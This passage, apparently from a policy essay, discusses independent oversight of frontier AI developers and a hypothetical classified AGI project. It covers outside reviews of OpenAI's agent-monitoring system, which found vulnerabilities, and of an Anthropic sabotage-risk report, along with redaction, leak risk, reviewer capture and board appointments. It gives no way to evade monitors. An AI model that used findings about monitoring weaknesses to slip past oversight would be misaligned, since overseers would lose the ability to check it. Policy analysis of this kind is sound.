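They could not have done the work in that time without AI help. A classified project will face the same choice, and should at least give its reviewers a model from a different developer, so that the model being assessed is not also used to assess itself.

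### Who gets to read the findings

Outsiders' access improved over the following months, but publication remained a problem. Between July 21 and August 11, METR and Redwood had also examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, and the reviewers could not say what OpenAI had removed from it. They also had not verified the company's repairs.

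In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models stayed off limits. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question the redactions without revealing what they hide.

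A separate review that had begun earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much redaction can still remove. It concerns how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could publish its main conclusions and a description of what was missing. One conclusion, reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions as a way to avoid showing others how to go faster. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that "this makes it harder for others to check METR's work".

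Readers of that report have to trust METR much as readers of Blair's dossier had to trust him about the unpublished intelligence. But METR at least told them which important evidence it could not discuss, a warning that the October 2002 white paper on Iraq did not include.

Like the companies, a classified project can't publish the evidence, but it could do better than they do by showing all of it to people with clearances who don't work for the director, such as the board or the staff of a congressional committee. They should also see the project's internal disagreements, so that they don't have to discover every weakness from scratch. In a 2025 review, METR received the full text of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, along with a draft critique of the report by the company's stress-testing team.

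### Leaks, delay and capture

Every reviewer is another person who might leak. If one reader in 10,000 leaks each year, as assumed earlier, a staff of 2,000 has a yearly leak risk of about 18 percent, and adding 20 reviewers raises it by less than 0.2 percentage points. The increase would be larger if the reviewers saw things that most of the staff didn't, but the project can limit the added risk. At OpenAI, the people who reviewed the monitoring system had escorts and used company computers that never left the building.

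In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo argues that officials exaggerate the harm from leaks, because China will probably learn what is happening anyway and the argument in a safety case would do little to speed up its progress. He still expects the White House to exclude most outside experts as potential leakers. His argument is weaker for some of the evidence behind a safety case, which could give foreign governments the same roadmap that McCandlish worries about giving competitors.

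Delay is a more serious drawback. The short investigation at OpenAI took four weeks from the first visit to publication. If each of Hastings-Woodhouse's four checkpoints took as long, every model would spend 16 weeks in review. Reviewers who work in the project all year could be much faster, because they would already know the systems and could start before the checkpoint. Some delay would remain, and Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that her rules would in effect slow the development of AGI. The current administration seems less willing to accept delay. According to MeriTalk, Clayton said in October that the government should know about each step while "not holding people back", an approach that would give it access but no power to stop work.

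Reviewers can also become too friendly with the people they review, which economists call capture. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and experts quoted by Reuters see this as a threat to independence. METR takes no payment from the companies, but it can't do this work without their permission. Its team at OpenAI knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. METR says this influenced some judgment calls in drafting and redaction, although the team stood by its conclusions.

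The pressure would be stronger in a classified project. METR can fall out with one company and still work with another, but a reviewer who loses access to the only government project has no other project to review. Someone other than the director should therefore choose the reviewers and give them fixed terms. The National Academy of Sciences already keeps a list of qualified candidates for the nuclear weapons board, and could keep one for this project. Replacing reviewers regularly would keep them from getting too close to the staff, but would waste skills that few people have.

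### A board chosen by the president

The board's greatest difficulty is that the president who appoints its members may also be the person most eager to use the model. The administration's existing AI body does not guard against this. AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reproduces the announcement, which names four administration officials as leaders and has them report to the president and his chief of staff. This arrangement is normal for coordinating policy, but a safety board built the same way would report to the president while judging a project he may be eager to use.

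Senate confirmation, limits on party membership and staggered terms would make it harder to fill the board with loyalists. These rules would not stop a president from firing members, as Hanson's case shows, or from leaving seats empty, which a president might prefer to having a hostile board.

Congress could reduce that temptation by barring a model from proceeding until the board approves it, which is how Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints work. If the law instead let models proceed unless the board objected, nothing would stop them while the board had too few members to vote. Requiring approval would give a president who wants the model a reason to appoint members quickly. The president could still nominate people who were sure to vote yes, but would have to defend them in the Senate.

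None of this helps if a president ignores the law, which would be easier in a project that few people knew about. The board could not tell the public, and a court might never hear of the case. The only remaining check would be a staff member who knew the model had skipped a checkpoint and could lawfully tell Congress.
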